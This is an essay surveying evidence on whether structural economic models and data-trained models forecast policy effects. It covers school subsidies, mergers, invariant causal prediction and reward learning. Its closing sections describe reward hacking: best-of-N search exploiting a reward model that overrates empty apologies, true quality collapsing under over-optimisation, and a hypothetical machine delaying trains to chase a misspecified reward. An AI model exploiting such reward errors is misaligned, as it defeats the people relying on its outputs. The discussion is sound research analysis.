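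Todd and Wolpin's model predicted school attendance among subsidised 12- to 15-year-olds to within one percentage point, at about 75% for girls and 77% for boys. Predicting the change that the subsidy caused was a harder test. For girls, three ways of analysing the experiment gave increases of between 7.9 and 10.3 percentage points. The model's forecast was 10.1 points when Todd and Wolpin applied it to the programme villages, and slightly below the experimental range when they applied it to the comparison villages. For boys, the model predicted an increase of similar size, but the measured effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

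The test was not very precise, because the comparison covered 223 girls and 262 boys in the programme villages and each measured attendance rate has a margin of error of more than five percentage points. Chance may have contributed to both the model's success in forecasting for girls and its failure for boys. Todd and Wolpin studied only landless families. In the full sample, the measured effects for boys were larger and close to those for girls.

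The model did worse for children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age. It overestimated their attendance under the subsidy by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, although the experiment measured the effect on this small group imprecisely. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to calculate that paying only for sixth grade and above, at higher rates but the same total cost, would increase the programme's effect on years of schooling by about a quarter. The error matters because this plan, which the experiment did not test, would move money towards the grades in which the model had made its largest errors.

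They also warn that their forecasts hold children's wages fixed. If a national programme drew many children out of work, employers might pay the remaining children more, and some parents would then send their children to work instead of school. An accurate forecast for a few hundred villages would not show whether this would happen nationally.

### Pensions, teachers and sales staff

Todd and Wolpin say that no simpler statistical method could have attempted their forecast, because the data contained no suitable variation in the cost of schooling. They describe a 1992 study by Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise that does allow a comparison between structural and simpler models. A firm's pension plan gave workers a strong reason to stay until 55 and to leave before 65. In 1982 the firm offered a bonus to those over 55 who retired. The researchers fitted their models to earlier data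 and forecast how many workers would take the offer. A structural model, in which workers plan ahead, forecast the bonus's effect better than a probit model, which is closely related to the logit and did not represent workers' planning.

Structural models do not always forecast better than non-structural ones. In 1997 Michael Keane and Wolpin fitted a model of career choice to American men aged 16 to 26 and used it to forecast the jobs of men aged 27 to 44. It predicted white-collar employment better than a non-structural model did, but blue-collar employment worse. This test was easier than the one with the pension bonus because no policy had changed.

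Other researchers have used a structural model to explain an experiment's result. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, in *Monitoring Works*, studied 113 schools in India. In 57 of them, chosen at random, dated photographs recorded whether the teacher came to work each day, and pay depended on attendance. Teachers were absent 42% of the time in the comparison schools and 21% in the others. The experiment introduced the cameras and the new pay together, so simply comparing the schools cannot show which change reduced absence.

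The pay formula helps to separate the effect of pay from that of monitoring because pay did not rise by the same amount for each day attended. Suppose a bonus starts after ten days of attendance in a month. A teacher who can no longer reach ten days is still on camera but has nothing more to earn by coming. If she then stays at home, the money had been bringing her in. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2010), in *Incentives Work*, fitted a model of teachers' day-to-day decisions and concluded that their response to pay alone could explain the difference between the two groups of schools. This is useful evidence about the mechanism but weaker evidence of forecasting, because the researchers already knew the difference when they reported that the model could explain it.

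In *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, Misra and Nair studied 87 salespeople at one company, using three years of sales records and pay plans. The company paid commissions and bonuses and set quotas based on past performance, so a salesperson might hold back an order this quarter to avoid a higher target later. Misra and Nair modelled this behaviour and used the model to look for a more profitable pay plan. After the company adopted their recommendations, behaviour changed as the model had predicted, and revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year.

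This is the clearest example among these cases of a forecast that people acted on before they knew the result. But it concerns one firm, whose revenue could also have changed for reasons unrelated to pay. The outcome shows that the new plan did better than the old one, but not that a simpler model would have recommended a worse plan.

### Simulated mergers

When two competitors want to merge, a competition authority usually has to decide before it can observe the effect on prices. Economists can simulate the merger by estimating how customers switch between products as prices change, assuming how the firms compete, and using both to infer the firms' costs from current prices. They then calculate the prices the merged firm would choose.

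Suppose two airlines fly the same route, and each sells

tickets = 70 − 2 × own fare + rival's fare

Two airlines each charge 40 and sell 30 tickets. If each sets its own fare to maximise its own profit, a fare of 40 implies that a passenger costs 25 to carry. A merged airline would raise both fares, because a customer who leaves one of its flights may book the other. With the same costs, it would charge 47.50.

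But the records also fit two airlines that already avoid undercutting each other and set fares as a single owner would. In that case, a fare of 40 implies a cost of 10, and the merger does not change fares.

| Before the merger | Cost per passenger before | Cost per passenger after | Fare after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines compete | 25 | 25 | 47.50 |
| Airlines compete | 25 | 15 | 42.50 |
| Airlines set fares jointly | 10 | 10 | 40.00 |

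The passengers' behaviour is the same in every row. An analyst could know their tastes perfectly and still forecast anything from no change to a 19% rise, depending on what she assumed about the airlines.

Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, compared simulations of five American airline mergers from the 1980s with the fares that followed. The standard method did not generally forecast fares accurately. Peters then used post-merger data to see what the simulations had missed, and concluded that departures from the firms' assumed behaviour played an important part in the errors. An earlier version of the paper covered six mergers and had more favourable results. The change of ownership could account for a large part of the price change, and changes in costs or in how the firms competed explained most of the rest.

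Both versions cast doubt on a simulation that includes only the change of ownership. An authority deciding whether to block a merger needs to know the total effect on prices, and it has to decide before any post-merger data are available.

Better assumptions about competition might help. An analyst can check, for example, whether a model implies realistic costs. *Simulating a Homogenous Product Merger* (Greenfield, Kreisle and Williams) did something similar for the oil company Tesoro's 2013 purchase of a BP refinery in Los Angeles. It found that adding a group of small firms that take the market price as given produced more plausible profit margins than the standard model did. Such a check can rule out a poor description of how firms compete now, but they may compete differently once there are fewer of them. *Merger Simulation Evaluation in the U.S. Airline Industry*, a master's thesis (Linder,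 2023), still described the accuracy of standard simulations as a largely unanswered question.

### Forecasts made in advance and successes reported afterwards

Apart from the sales plan test, most of these tests were done after the outcome was known. McFadden set out to forecast ridership before BART opened, but the comparison that gives 6.3% used people interviewed afterwards. In the studies of the pension bonus, the school subsidy and the airline mergers, researchers held back data on events that had already happened.

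Structural modellers commonly revise a model until it fits, so a good fit to the data they used is weak evidence that the model is right. Holding data back offers some protection against this. In a later survey, *The Best of Both Worlds*, Todd and Wolpin (2023) argue that data withheld from an experiment provide a better test. If the forecast fails, the model must be at fault, because randomisation ensures that the two groups are otherwise alike. *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, however, calls the method intuitively appealing but "not well grounded". The protection also disappears if researchers revise the model after seeing the withheld results, and readers of the published paper usually can't tell whether they did. Researchers could remove this doubt by depositing their forecast with someone else before the results come in.

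Successes may also be more likely than failures to be published. A firm whose new pay plan had lost money, for example, might not have wanted anyone to write about it. Suppose a model's forecasts are unbiased but their errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. About one in six forecasts will fall within a point of the truth by luck. If ten teams use such models, the chance that at least one gets that close is 82%. A reader who hears only about that team will think the method is far more accurate than it is.

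The BART figure shows how a result can lose its qualifications as people repeat it. McFadden wrote in ACCESS Magazine that his team had been "right for the wrong reasons" to some extent, because it overestimated how far people would walk to public transport. Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden* gives the 6.3% forecast and the 6.2% outcome without that qualification.

One remedy is to examine every case of a given kind. In 1989 Don Pickrell compared forecast and actual ridership for all ten federally funded American rail projects then in operation. According to Transfers Magazine (2019), the forecasts were too high by 65% on average. The government had been ranking projects by expected ridership relative to cost, which gave cities a reason to welcome high forecasts. The forecasters did not necessarily use McFadden's method, so these figures don't test it. But according to another article in ACCESS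 Magazine, few later rail forecasts came close to actual ridership, even though his models were available to anyone. Even a method that can forecast well is of little help to planners if the people who commission forecasts prefer a different answer.

### Which changes the models have handled

Structural models have done best with changes in prices and pay, when people had already faced similar trade-offs. Workers had weighed pensions against wages before the firm offered its bonus, and the salespeople had already worked under quotas and commissions. The results for Mexican girls suggest that a model can sometimes use people's response to one kind of money to predict their response to another, although the results for boys are a reason for caution. The appeal of a new product is harder to forecast, because it may depend on features that no existing product has.

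There is much less evidence about changes to eligibility rules. PROGRESA had an eligibility test, but the experiment did not vary it. Changing who qualifies can alter who applies and, over time, lead people to change their lives to qualify. Todd and Wolpin's model allows parents to have more children because of the subsidy, but it predicts that the average family would grow only from 4.24 to 4.28 children. The experiment lasted only a few years, which was too short to check that forecast.

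Structural models have been least accurate at forecasting the effects of changes in market structure. Data from before a merger show how customers respond to prices, but may contain no example of how the remaining firms behave with one fewer competitor. The mayor could therefore place some trust in a structural model's forecast for a new bus fare, provided past fares varied for reasons unrelated to demand. She should place less trust in a forecast for a new tram line, and the least in one for the sale of the bus company to its only rival.

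## Whether models trained on large datasets learn what stays fixed

Suppose a transport planner has three figures for each of many bus stations: how often buses run (X), how many people ride (Y) and how many used tickets the cleaners sweep up (Z). Frequent buses attract riders, and riders drop tickets. Measured as differences from their averages, in suitable units,

Y = X + noise with a variance of 1

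Z = Y + noise with a variance of 0.1

where X also has a variance of 1. Predicting ridership from bus frequency leaves an error variance of 1. Predicting it from tickets leaves only 2 − 2²/2.1 = 0.095, because ridership has a variance of 2, tickets have a variance of 2.1, and the covariance between them is 2. Yet scattering old tickets on the floor would not bring in a single rider, and running more buses would.

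Shmueli's false model predicted better than the true one only in small samples, but tickets remain the better predictor however many stations the planner studies. Even if the planner uses both variables, the formula that predicts best is 0.09X + 0.91Z, and a planner who read its coefficients as effects would wrongly conclude that extra buses hardly matter.

The records don't even show the direction of causation. If the noise is normally distributed, the same data are consistent with a world in which each unit of tickets adds 0.95 units of riders and the city sends more buses to busy stations. *CAFE* (2026), which tests a method for predicting individual counterfactual outcomes, treats this as uncertainty that observational data alone cannot resolve, and tries to report it instead of picking one answer.

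Some researchers nevertheless expect models to learn what stays fixed from varied data, where economists would rely on theory. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, discusses the models that AI systems use to predict how their surroundings will change. It claims that the diversity of the training data, rather than the structure of the model, limits how well a system can generalise in the physical world. But it concedes that the most important events, such as rare failures, may never appear in a fixed set of training data. This limitation also applies to policies that nobody has tried.

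### Comparing environments

Varied data can reveal which predictors have an unstable relationship with the outcome, if the planner records where the data came from. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned Haavelmo's idea of autonomy into a statistical procedure. An environment is a set of observations made under the same conditions, such as one city or one period. If an analyst predicts an outcome from all its direct causes, the formula and the spread of its errors should be the same in every environment, provided nothing has interfered with the outcome itself.

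The table shows how the two formulas for ridership fare in four environments.

| Environment | Variance of ridership | Using X: slope, error variance | Using Z: slope, error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1, 1 | 0.95, 0.095 |
| Bus frequency varies more (variance 4) | 5 | 1, 1 | 0.98, 0.098 |
| Cleaners count carelessly (noise 2) | 2 | 1, 1 | 0.50, 1 |
| Riders behave less regularly (noise 4) | 5 | 1, 4 | 0.98, 0.098 |

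The procedure tries every set of candidate predictors, including the empty set, and discards those whose formula changes between environments. It then identifies as causes only the variables that appear in every remaining set. The careless count rules out the tickets, but ridership has the same distribution as before, so the empty set remains and the procedure identifies no cause. Adding the environment with more varied timetables rules out the empty set. With the first three environments and enough data, only bus frequency is left.

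The planner doesn't need to know what changed in each environment. Peters and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which biologists disabled individual genes. One gene's activity varied more in those experiments than in ordinary cells. But at a given level of activity in a second gene, the first gene's activity had much the same distribution in the experiments as in ordinary cells. The second gene therefore remained a candidate cause of the first gene's activity.

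If all the environments are identical, every set of predictors can pass the invariance test, and the procedure returns nothing, which is better than returning a false cause. *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models* (2024) reports simulations in which a related method also failed to identify causes when the environments did not differ, but came close to its best performance when they differed moderately.

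### Limits of the method

In the last row of the table, riders' own behaviour changes, and the formula based on the true cause fails because its error variance rises from 1 to 4. With 100 observations per environment, the slope of the formula based on tickets changes by only about one standard error, so a test would usually miss it. An analyst who compared only the first and last rows would probably reject the true cause and keep tickets, which are a consequence.

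The Lucas critique concerns changes of this kind, since a new policy rule alters the equation the analyst wants to find. The procedure can still work if the analyst measures people's expectations and includes them as predictors, but ordinary records seldom contain them.

Feedback is also a problem, because Peters and colleagues exclude loops that pass through the outcome, such as the one a city creates by adding buses wherever ridership rises. They also mostly exclude hidden causes that affect both the predictors and the outcome. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) shows that if a direct cause is hidden, a related method can find only the things that cause it. For example, if frequent buses attract riders by shortening the wait, but nobody records waiting times, the method will find bus frequency instead. That is good enough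 until the city launches an app that lets people time their arrival, which makes their wait depend less on bus frequency.

The search also takes a lot of computation, since even thirty candidate predictors form more than a billion sets. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that no algorithm can quickly determine in every case whether a useful invariant formula exists, unless P = NP. That is a conjecture about hard computing problems that most specialists think is false.

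*Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) welcomed the approach but pointed out that analysts can rarely check a causal discovery with the data they have, so they can't be sure whether to trust it. Haavelmo's warning about long records of stability also applies here.

### What a robust agent must know

A neural network might learn about causes without anyone running such a procedure. Richens and Everitt prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that any agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned about causes. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Its regret is how far its choices fall short of the best available.

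The proof works by treating the agent's choices as measurements. Suppose a kiosk owner at the station decides each morning whether to hire a helper. She earns 1 if she hires on a busy day or doesn't hire on a quiet one, and nothing otherwise. The city announces that it will run frequent buses with probability *q* and otherwise close the station, which guarantees a quiet day. If she chooses perfectly, she will hire when

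*q* × chance of a busy day with frequent buses > 0.5

If she starts hiring once *q* passes 0.625, she must put that chance at 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Suppose the city then repeats the offer with infrequent buses, and she starts hiring only once *q* passes 0.9. She must now put the chance at 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. An observer has learned from her choices alone that buses affect the crowd, and by how much.

Richens and Everitt generalise this to networks of many variables. An observer who knows an agent's best choice under every mixture of a large class of interventions can reconstruct all the causes that affect its goal, except in a few finely balanced cases. If the agent's choices are only nearly perfect, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. When the agent's regret is small, the errors grow in proportion to it. They prove the converse too, that an agent with an accurate causal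 model can choose well under such interventions.

Both sides can cite the result as support. An agent can't be robust without knowing causes, as structural modellers have long argued, but its designers don't have to build that knowledge in. The theorem applies only to agents that choose well under an enormous range of interventions, so it doesn't show that training on a large dataset will produce a robust agent. A system that has encountered only a few interventions may choose well in those and badly elsewhere.

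It also covers only decisions that don't influence the surroundings. That includes the kiosk owner's decision to hire a helper, which doesn't change the number of passengers, but not the mayor's decision about fares, which she makes in order to change that number.

### Learning from people's choices

Human behaviour adds a difficulty that gene activity does not, because the way researchers collect choices can affect what people choose. Suppose a firm pays thousands of people online to choose between two gambles, and 30% of the answers are random clicks. When one gamble is plainly better, everyone paying attention picks it, but the random clicks reduce its share of the answers to 85%. A flexible model fitted to a million such answers will reproduce that 85% and predict the next million very well. A bank that uses the model to design savings accounts will expect 15% of customers to take an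 obviously worse one, even if people choose more carefully when their own savings are at stake.

Assuming that people click at random equally often on easy and difficult questions would correct the error, whereas more answers from the same website would not. When one option is obviously better, 15% of answers still pick the worse one. Random clickers pick it half the time, so 30% of answers are random. If 64% of all answers then favour a particular gamble, the share among attentive people is (0.64 − 0.15)/0.7 = 70%. The assumption could be wrong, for example if people click at random more often on difficult questions, but a planner can test it with a smaller group who have real money at stake. Designers who infer rewards from choices need a similar assumption.

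A model can also reproduce the overall distribution of behavior in a population without accurately predicting what individuals do. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained simulated households to imitate decisions in survey data. The simulated and observed distributions of consumption overlapped by 94.9%, but changes by individual households, especially in hours worked, were harder to predict. If two households swapped their spending, the distribution would stay the same, so a close match between distributions is weak evidence about how any household would respond to a tax.

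For the rest of the economy, Mi and colleagues kept a structural model of how households' decisions combine to produce next year's output and debt, because learning these relations from data alone remains difficult. Policy can change them, its effects can take years to appear, and few datasets follow households, firms and markets through the same events. The combined model's forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8% of actual output, consumption and productive capital. But such totals usually change slowly, and the model did worse at sharp turning points such as 2020.

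One test compared a trained model with an established structural model on the effects of government borrowing. The trained model reproduced some of the structural model's short-run responses, which shows that the two models partly agree but not that either matches a real economy. In another test, language models chose tax policies. When they first tried the options in an economic model, simulated GDP during an epidemic shock was 10.29% higher than when they chose directly.

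### Simulated economies with new rules

In an artificial economy, a researcher can change the policy rule and calculate exactly how the economy would behave. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, does this with eight standard forward-looking models of the kind that central banks use. Xu trains computer programs under one policy rule to predict the next period's economy from the current period's, then tests them under another rule. The programs are given the next period's random shocks, so they have to learn only how the economy works.

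The programs range from a straight-line formula to a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. The table gives their errors after the policy rule changes, in units of each variable's usual variation under the old rule. Under the old rule, errors were between about 0.004 and 0.08. "Varied" training used the same number of observations but drew them from many policy rules and from rare shocks.

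| Economy and new rule | Transformer, old rule only | Transformer, varied | Straight line, old rule only | Straight line, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: more government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Job search: higher unemployment benefit | 4.23 | 0.15 | 5.68 | 0.02 |
| Firm entry: cheaper to start a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 | 18.88 | 0.03 |
| Price-setting: stronger response to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
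| Two countries: response to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Programs trained under the old rule failed badly in the first three economies, where the new rule created conditions that had never occurred before. Cheaper entry, for example, raised the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4. In the last two economies, the new rule kept conditions within a narrower range than before, and the errors stayed small.

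The pattern suggests that unfamiliar conditions, more than any change in people's decision rules, caused most of the damage. But the small errors may be less reassuring than they look. If a stricter central bank halves the usual swings in inflation, an error of 0.19 relative to the old swings is 0.38 relative to the new ones.

Varied training removed most of the large errors, which seems to favour the data side. The straight line did better than the transformer in every row once both had varied data, so flexibility was not the reason. But the varied data came from a structural model, because no real country has had so many different rules, and any errors in that model carry over to models trained on its data. If an economist generates a million simulated bus passengers who are less sensitive to price than real ones, even a model that learns their behaviour perfectly will underestimate how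 many riders a fare cut attracts.

Xu acknowledges two gaps in the design. The varied training data covered the range of rules used in the test, so the programs did not have to predict the effects of an entirely new rule. Xu also did not try equally varied data from a source without economic theory, which would show whether the theory contributed anything beyond variety. Using an approximate theory did not guarantee better predictions. After extreme shocks, a linear version of the basic structural model had an error of about 0.80, compared with about 0.37 for a small neural network trained on ordinary data.

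A blog post by Arpit Gupta and Alex Imas, *Can a Transformer "Learn" Economic Relationships?*, reports a more hopeful result. They trained a transformer on data from a simulated economy, then changed the economy's parameters to values it had not seen. Its forecasts followed the new economy closely, with average squared errors about a tenth of those of a traditional reduced-form model. When they asked it to predict the effect of a single policy shock, it usually got the initial direction and rough size right. But its predictions for later periods fluctuated too much and sometimes had the wrong sign. A central bank deciding how long to keep interest rates high would need accurate predictions for those later periods.

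The transformer also had an advantage in the comparison because, as Gupta and Imas later added, it had received the economy's parameters and shocks, which no real forecaster observes. In a further experiment it saw only the outcomes, and still forecast substantially better than a standard statistical filter. That strengthens the evidence that it forecasts well, but Gupta and Imas don't report that the errors about policy shocks went away. They also say they can't tell whether the transformer had learned the economy's structure in a usable form, and that work by Keyon Vafa and others makes them pessimistic. In one test from that work, a transformer predicted the paths of planets very accurately without forming any internal representation of gravity.

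kawine, in *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled*, thinks the result fits a general pattern in AI, in which methods that exploit more computation overtake those that rely on human knowledge. Chess programs that searched more deeply, for example, beat programs full of grandmasters' advice. But the rules of chess are known and fixed, so a program can play as many practice games as it likes. Economists can generate unlimited practice data only by assuming that they already know how people will respond.

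### Whether the right causal graph helps

In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) tested whether models with more accurate maps of causes predict better when conditions change, as one might expect if knowing causes makes a model robust. The tests used simulated agents that had to coordinate, for example by opening two doors in the right order or passing each other in a narrow corridor. A standard algorithm first used records of the agents' behaviour to infer a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. Most of the models then used the graph to determine which inputs to rely on, while one type received no graph.

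Ghosh trained 1,240 models and tested them on agents that behaved very differently from those in the training records. Among comparable models, less accurate graphs were associated with less accurate predictions, with a correlation of 0.59. But the correlation was 0.69 for models that never received a graph, even though the graph's quality couldn't have affected their predictions.

The amount of randomness in the agents' recorded actions explained the correlation. Random actions serve as small experiments because they separate an action's effect from the agent's reasons for taking it. They made both the graphs and the predictions more accurate. When Ghosh held the amount of randomness fixed, the correlation fell to −0.01.

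The graph helped when the models' input covered only part of a room and the room was larger than the one in training. In those tests, the main graph-based model made about half the error of the model without a graph (0.53 times as much). When the input covered the whole room, the graph made predictions worse by blocking useful information. A deliberately corrupted graph hurt predictions in every group of tests.

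The graph helped most when Ghosh swapped the states of the doors, creating a combination that could not occur in normal play. No model predicted the doors correctly, but the graph-based model still predicted the agents' own movements well because the graph excluded the misleading door readings from that calculation. The model without a graph used those readings, and its error in predicting the movements was at least about 90 times as large.

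Training on more random behaviour did not always help. When Ghosh rearranged the rooms, error rose to 5.3 times its original level for models trained on highly random behaviour, and to 1.9 times for models trained on nearly normal behaviour. The random actions had covered more of the original rooms but provided no information about the new layouts.

*A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (2026) reports that giving a model the true graph improved its predictions of interventions and counterfactuals, though not of ordinary observations. This seems to conflict with Ghosh's result, but the two are compatible if a graph is useful mainly for supplying what the data lack. Ghosh also used estimated graphs rather than true ones. Neither result bears much on the Lucas critique, since Ghosh's agents followed programmed strategies and did not change their plans in response to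 a newly announced rule.

### What would vindicate each side

A fair test would have both sides use the same records to forecast the effects of a kind of policy absent from those records. Suppose researchers collect ridership data from 200 cities that have changed their fares, many for reasons unrelated to demand, but have never made buses free. One team trains a flexible model on all the data, and another fits a structural model of how commuters choose. Both teams register their forecasts before 20 of the cities abolish fares on randomly chosen dates.

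The data side would be proved right if the flexible model predicted the change in ridership at least as well as the structural one, and did the same for other new kinds of policy. Its training data could not come from a structural simulator, because that data would already reflect the theory. Predicting the level of ridership accurately would not be enough. If ridership rises from 60% to 66%, a forecast of no change is off by only six percentage points but misses the whole effect.

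After one win, structural modellers would still need to show that the structure was responsible, by repeating the test with a deliberately wrong theory or with equally varied data from a source that uses no theory. If the advantage remained with the wrong theory, or disappeared against the theory-free data, the variety of the data would be the better explanation. Xu proposes part of this test for simulated economies, training on some policy rules and withholding others entirely. This requires little more than computer time, but only observing the real cities could show whether commuters behave as the simulator assumes.

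## What must stay fixed for a learned reward to guide action

Structural economists expect people's decision rules to change with policy while the tastes behind those rules stay the same. Designers who use inverse reinforcement learning make a similar assumption about reward functions. A machine that only copied a commuter's trips would be no use if her station closed, but one that had learned what she wanted from the trips could plan new ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, give this hope of transferring a reward to new settings as one reason for learning it.

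When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, they acknowledged that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). This ambiguity may not matter if a machine only has to imitate a person, but it matters a great deal if the machine is to act on her preferences, particularly by doing something she could not do herself.

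### One train, two rewards

Suppose a commuter can reach work only by train. Each morning she can go to work or stay at home, which is worth 0 to her. One reward function gives her 10 for being at work and −4 for the train ride. Another gives her 6 for the ride and nothing for being at work. Both make the trip worth 6, so both predict that she will go. If she sometimes stays at home by mistake, they also predict the same number of mistakes, because the logit formula uses only the difference in reward between the options.

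Now a machine can offer her a car. Under both reward functions, the drive itself is worth −1.

| What she values | Train to work | Car to work |
|---|---|---|
| The workplace | −4 + 10 = 6 | −1 + 10 = 9 |
| The train | 6 + 0 = 6 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

A machine that has learned the first reward function will send the car, and one that has learned the second will not. More weekday records would not help show which function is right, because on weekdays she never has the ride without the workplace, but records from a few Sundays might. If she stays at home when the office is closed, the second function is wrong, since it makes the ride worth 6 on any day.

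In a post on an AI alignment forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe a case where the records do include the decisive event but a measure of fit gives it little weight. A person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks is right on 99% of the days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but if it wrongly predicts that she will rest on two of the 99 days, it will score 98%, lower than the first model.

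If the boring task is studying for an exam, a machine using the more accurate model would find more material for her to study, while a machine using the less accurate model would help her pass. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as the one for day 100. But a designer already needs some idea of what the person is trying to achieve to identify those predictions.

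One objection is that a model with the right goal would also predict details, such as which chapters she reads, and so be more accurate after all. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but not reassuring, because simple models of word sequences had predicted text better than models based on linguists' theories of sentence structure.

### Behaviour without a theory of mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann call the link between a person's reward function and her behaviour a planner. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner may produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

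A less trivial example is a commuter who hates her job and always chooses what is worst for her. She makes the same trips as a commuter who likes her job and always chooses what is best for her. Offering each a car would not distinguish them, because both would take it. But a machine built to help them should take the one who likes her job to work and keep the other at home.

They also show how badly a machine could do if it made no assumptions about the planner. Suppose it must either take the commuter to work or leave her at home, and that one of these is worth 1 to her and the other −1. Whichever it chooses, it may leave her 2 worse off than the other option would. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and nothing the machine has seen her do can reduce it further. They prove more generally that the worst-case loss of any strategy is at least half the largest loss that any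 strategy could cause.

Scientists often choose the simpler of two explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails when inferring a reward from behaviour, because the simplest combinations of reward and planner are generally absurd, and simplicity does not usually favour a reward function over its exact opposite.

The theorem allows every conceivable planner, including implausible ones in which commuters try to make their own mornings worse. Designers who assume that people are mostly sensible can learn a lot from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that earlier researchers inferred preferences fairly well by considering only six plausible planners. But the assumption has to come from outside the records, like the assumptions economists use to choose among models that fit equally well. A much smaller mistake about the planner can also mislead. For example, a machine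 that assumes people know every café's opening hours could infer that someone who walked to a closed one wanted the walk.

### Which differences between rewards matter

Even if a designer knows exactly how the commuter plans, her behaviour will fit many reward functions. Some of the differences between these functions are harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which ones.

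Ng and colleagues identified one harmless change in 1999. It adds to the reward for each step

*g* × *F*(next state) − *F*(state)

where *F* assigns a number to every state and *g* is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. Suppose *g* is 0.9, and *F* is 5 on the station platform and 0 everywhere else. The commuter gains an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 by stepping onto the platform. When she leaves on the next step she loses 5, which is worth 4.5 at the time she arrived. The two cancel whether she boards a train or goes home. If she stands there for ever, she loses 0.5 at every step, and these losses also add up to 4.5. The change therefore leaves the best plan the same in every environment, including one with cars.

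Other changes are harmless only while each action leads to the same results with the same probabilities. Suppose trains are late 20% of the time. The commuter's true reward for a trip is 8 if the train is on time and −2 if it is late, but the machine has learned different values.

| Reward function | On time | Late | Average, 20% late | Average, 60% late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 8 | −2 | 6 | 2 |
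| Learned | 5 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

She chooses whether to travel before she knows if the train will be late, so her choice depends only on the average value of taking the train. If working at home is worth 4, both reward functions correctly predict that she takes the train. When track repairs make 60% of trains late, she should stay at home, but the machine will still send her to the station. If it could control the timetable, it would delay the trains.

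The error has no upper limit. A reward of −41 for a punctual train and 194 for a late one also averages 6 under the old timetable, but it averages 100 during the repairs. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's results differ between two environments, and its reward can depend on those results, then a reward function that fits perfectly in the first environment can give the action any average reward in the second.

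Economists face the same problem with dynamic discrete choice models, which describe people who make repeated choices and plan ahead. Some now ask whether the data determine a particular counterfactual, rather than whether they determine the model's parameters. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) cites a 2021 paper by Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues as part of this work. The commuter example shows why the two questions differ. A fare cut worth 1 to her raises the average from 6 to 7 under both reward functions, so a planner could forecast its effect without knowing which function is right. To forecast the effect of the repairs, he would need to know how much she dislikes late trains.

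A machine could ask whether she prefers punctual trains to late ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if her errors follow the logit formula exactly, an unlimited number of such comparisons would determine the reward for every step that can occur. The comparisons would not determine the reward for steps that are impossible in the original environment, such as getting into a car that never comes.

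Observing her in several environments would also help. If she stays at home during the repairs, the learned reward function in the table must be wrong. But new environments may not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the commuter who always chooses what is worst for her would behave the same way in each one as her sensible counterpart.

### Rewards learned from ratings

Developers of language models usually learn rewards from people's ratings rather than their daily behaviour. They fit a reward model to those ratings so that it can score answers, and commonly judge it by its accuracy, the share of test pairs of answers that it ranks as people did. But training a language model to raise the score changes its answers, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike those in the test.

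*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Such an error could pass a test. Suppose 90% of a system's answers are ordinary and worth 0.5, 9.9% are good and worth 1, and 0.1% are empty apologies worth 0. The reward model scores the ordinary and good answers correctly but gives the apologies 2. When one answer in a pair is better, the reward model picks it about 99% of the time.

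Now the system writes several answers to each question and submits the one with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-N sampling.

| Answers to choose from | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 1.99 | 0.01 |

As optimisation continues, the learned score keeps rising, but true quality improves at first and then collapses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this reward over-optimisation. The error in scoring apologies hardly affected the test because apologies were rare, but a stronger search finds them because they score so highly. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Leo Gao and colleagues found in experiments that the gap between the learned score and true quality grows predictably as optimisation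 becomes stronger.

An overall measure of quality can miss this kind of failure. In *CriticHack* (2026), simulated robots learned from a visual reward model. They succeeded at their tasks more often as training went on, but one kind of failure also became more common.

### How well accuracy predicts the result

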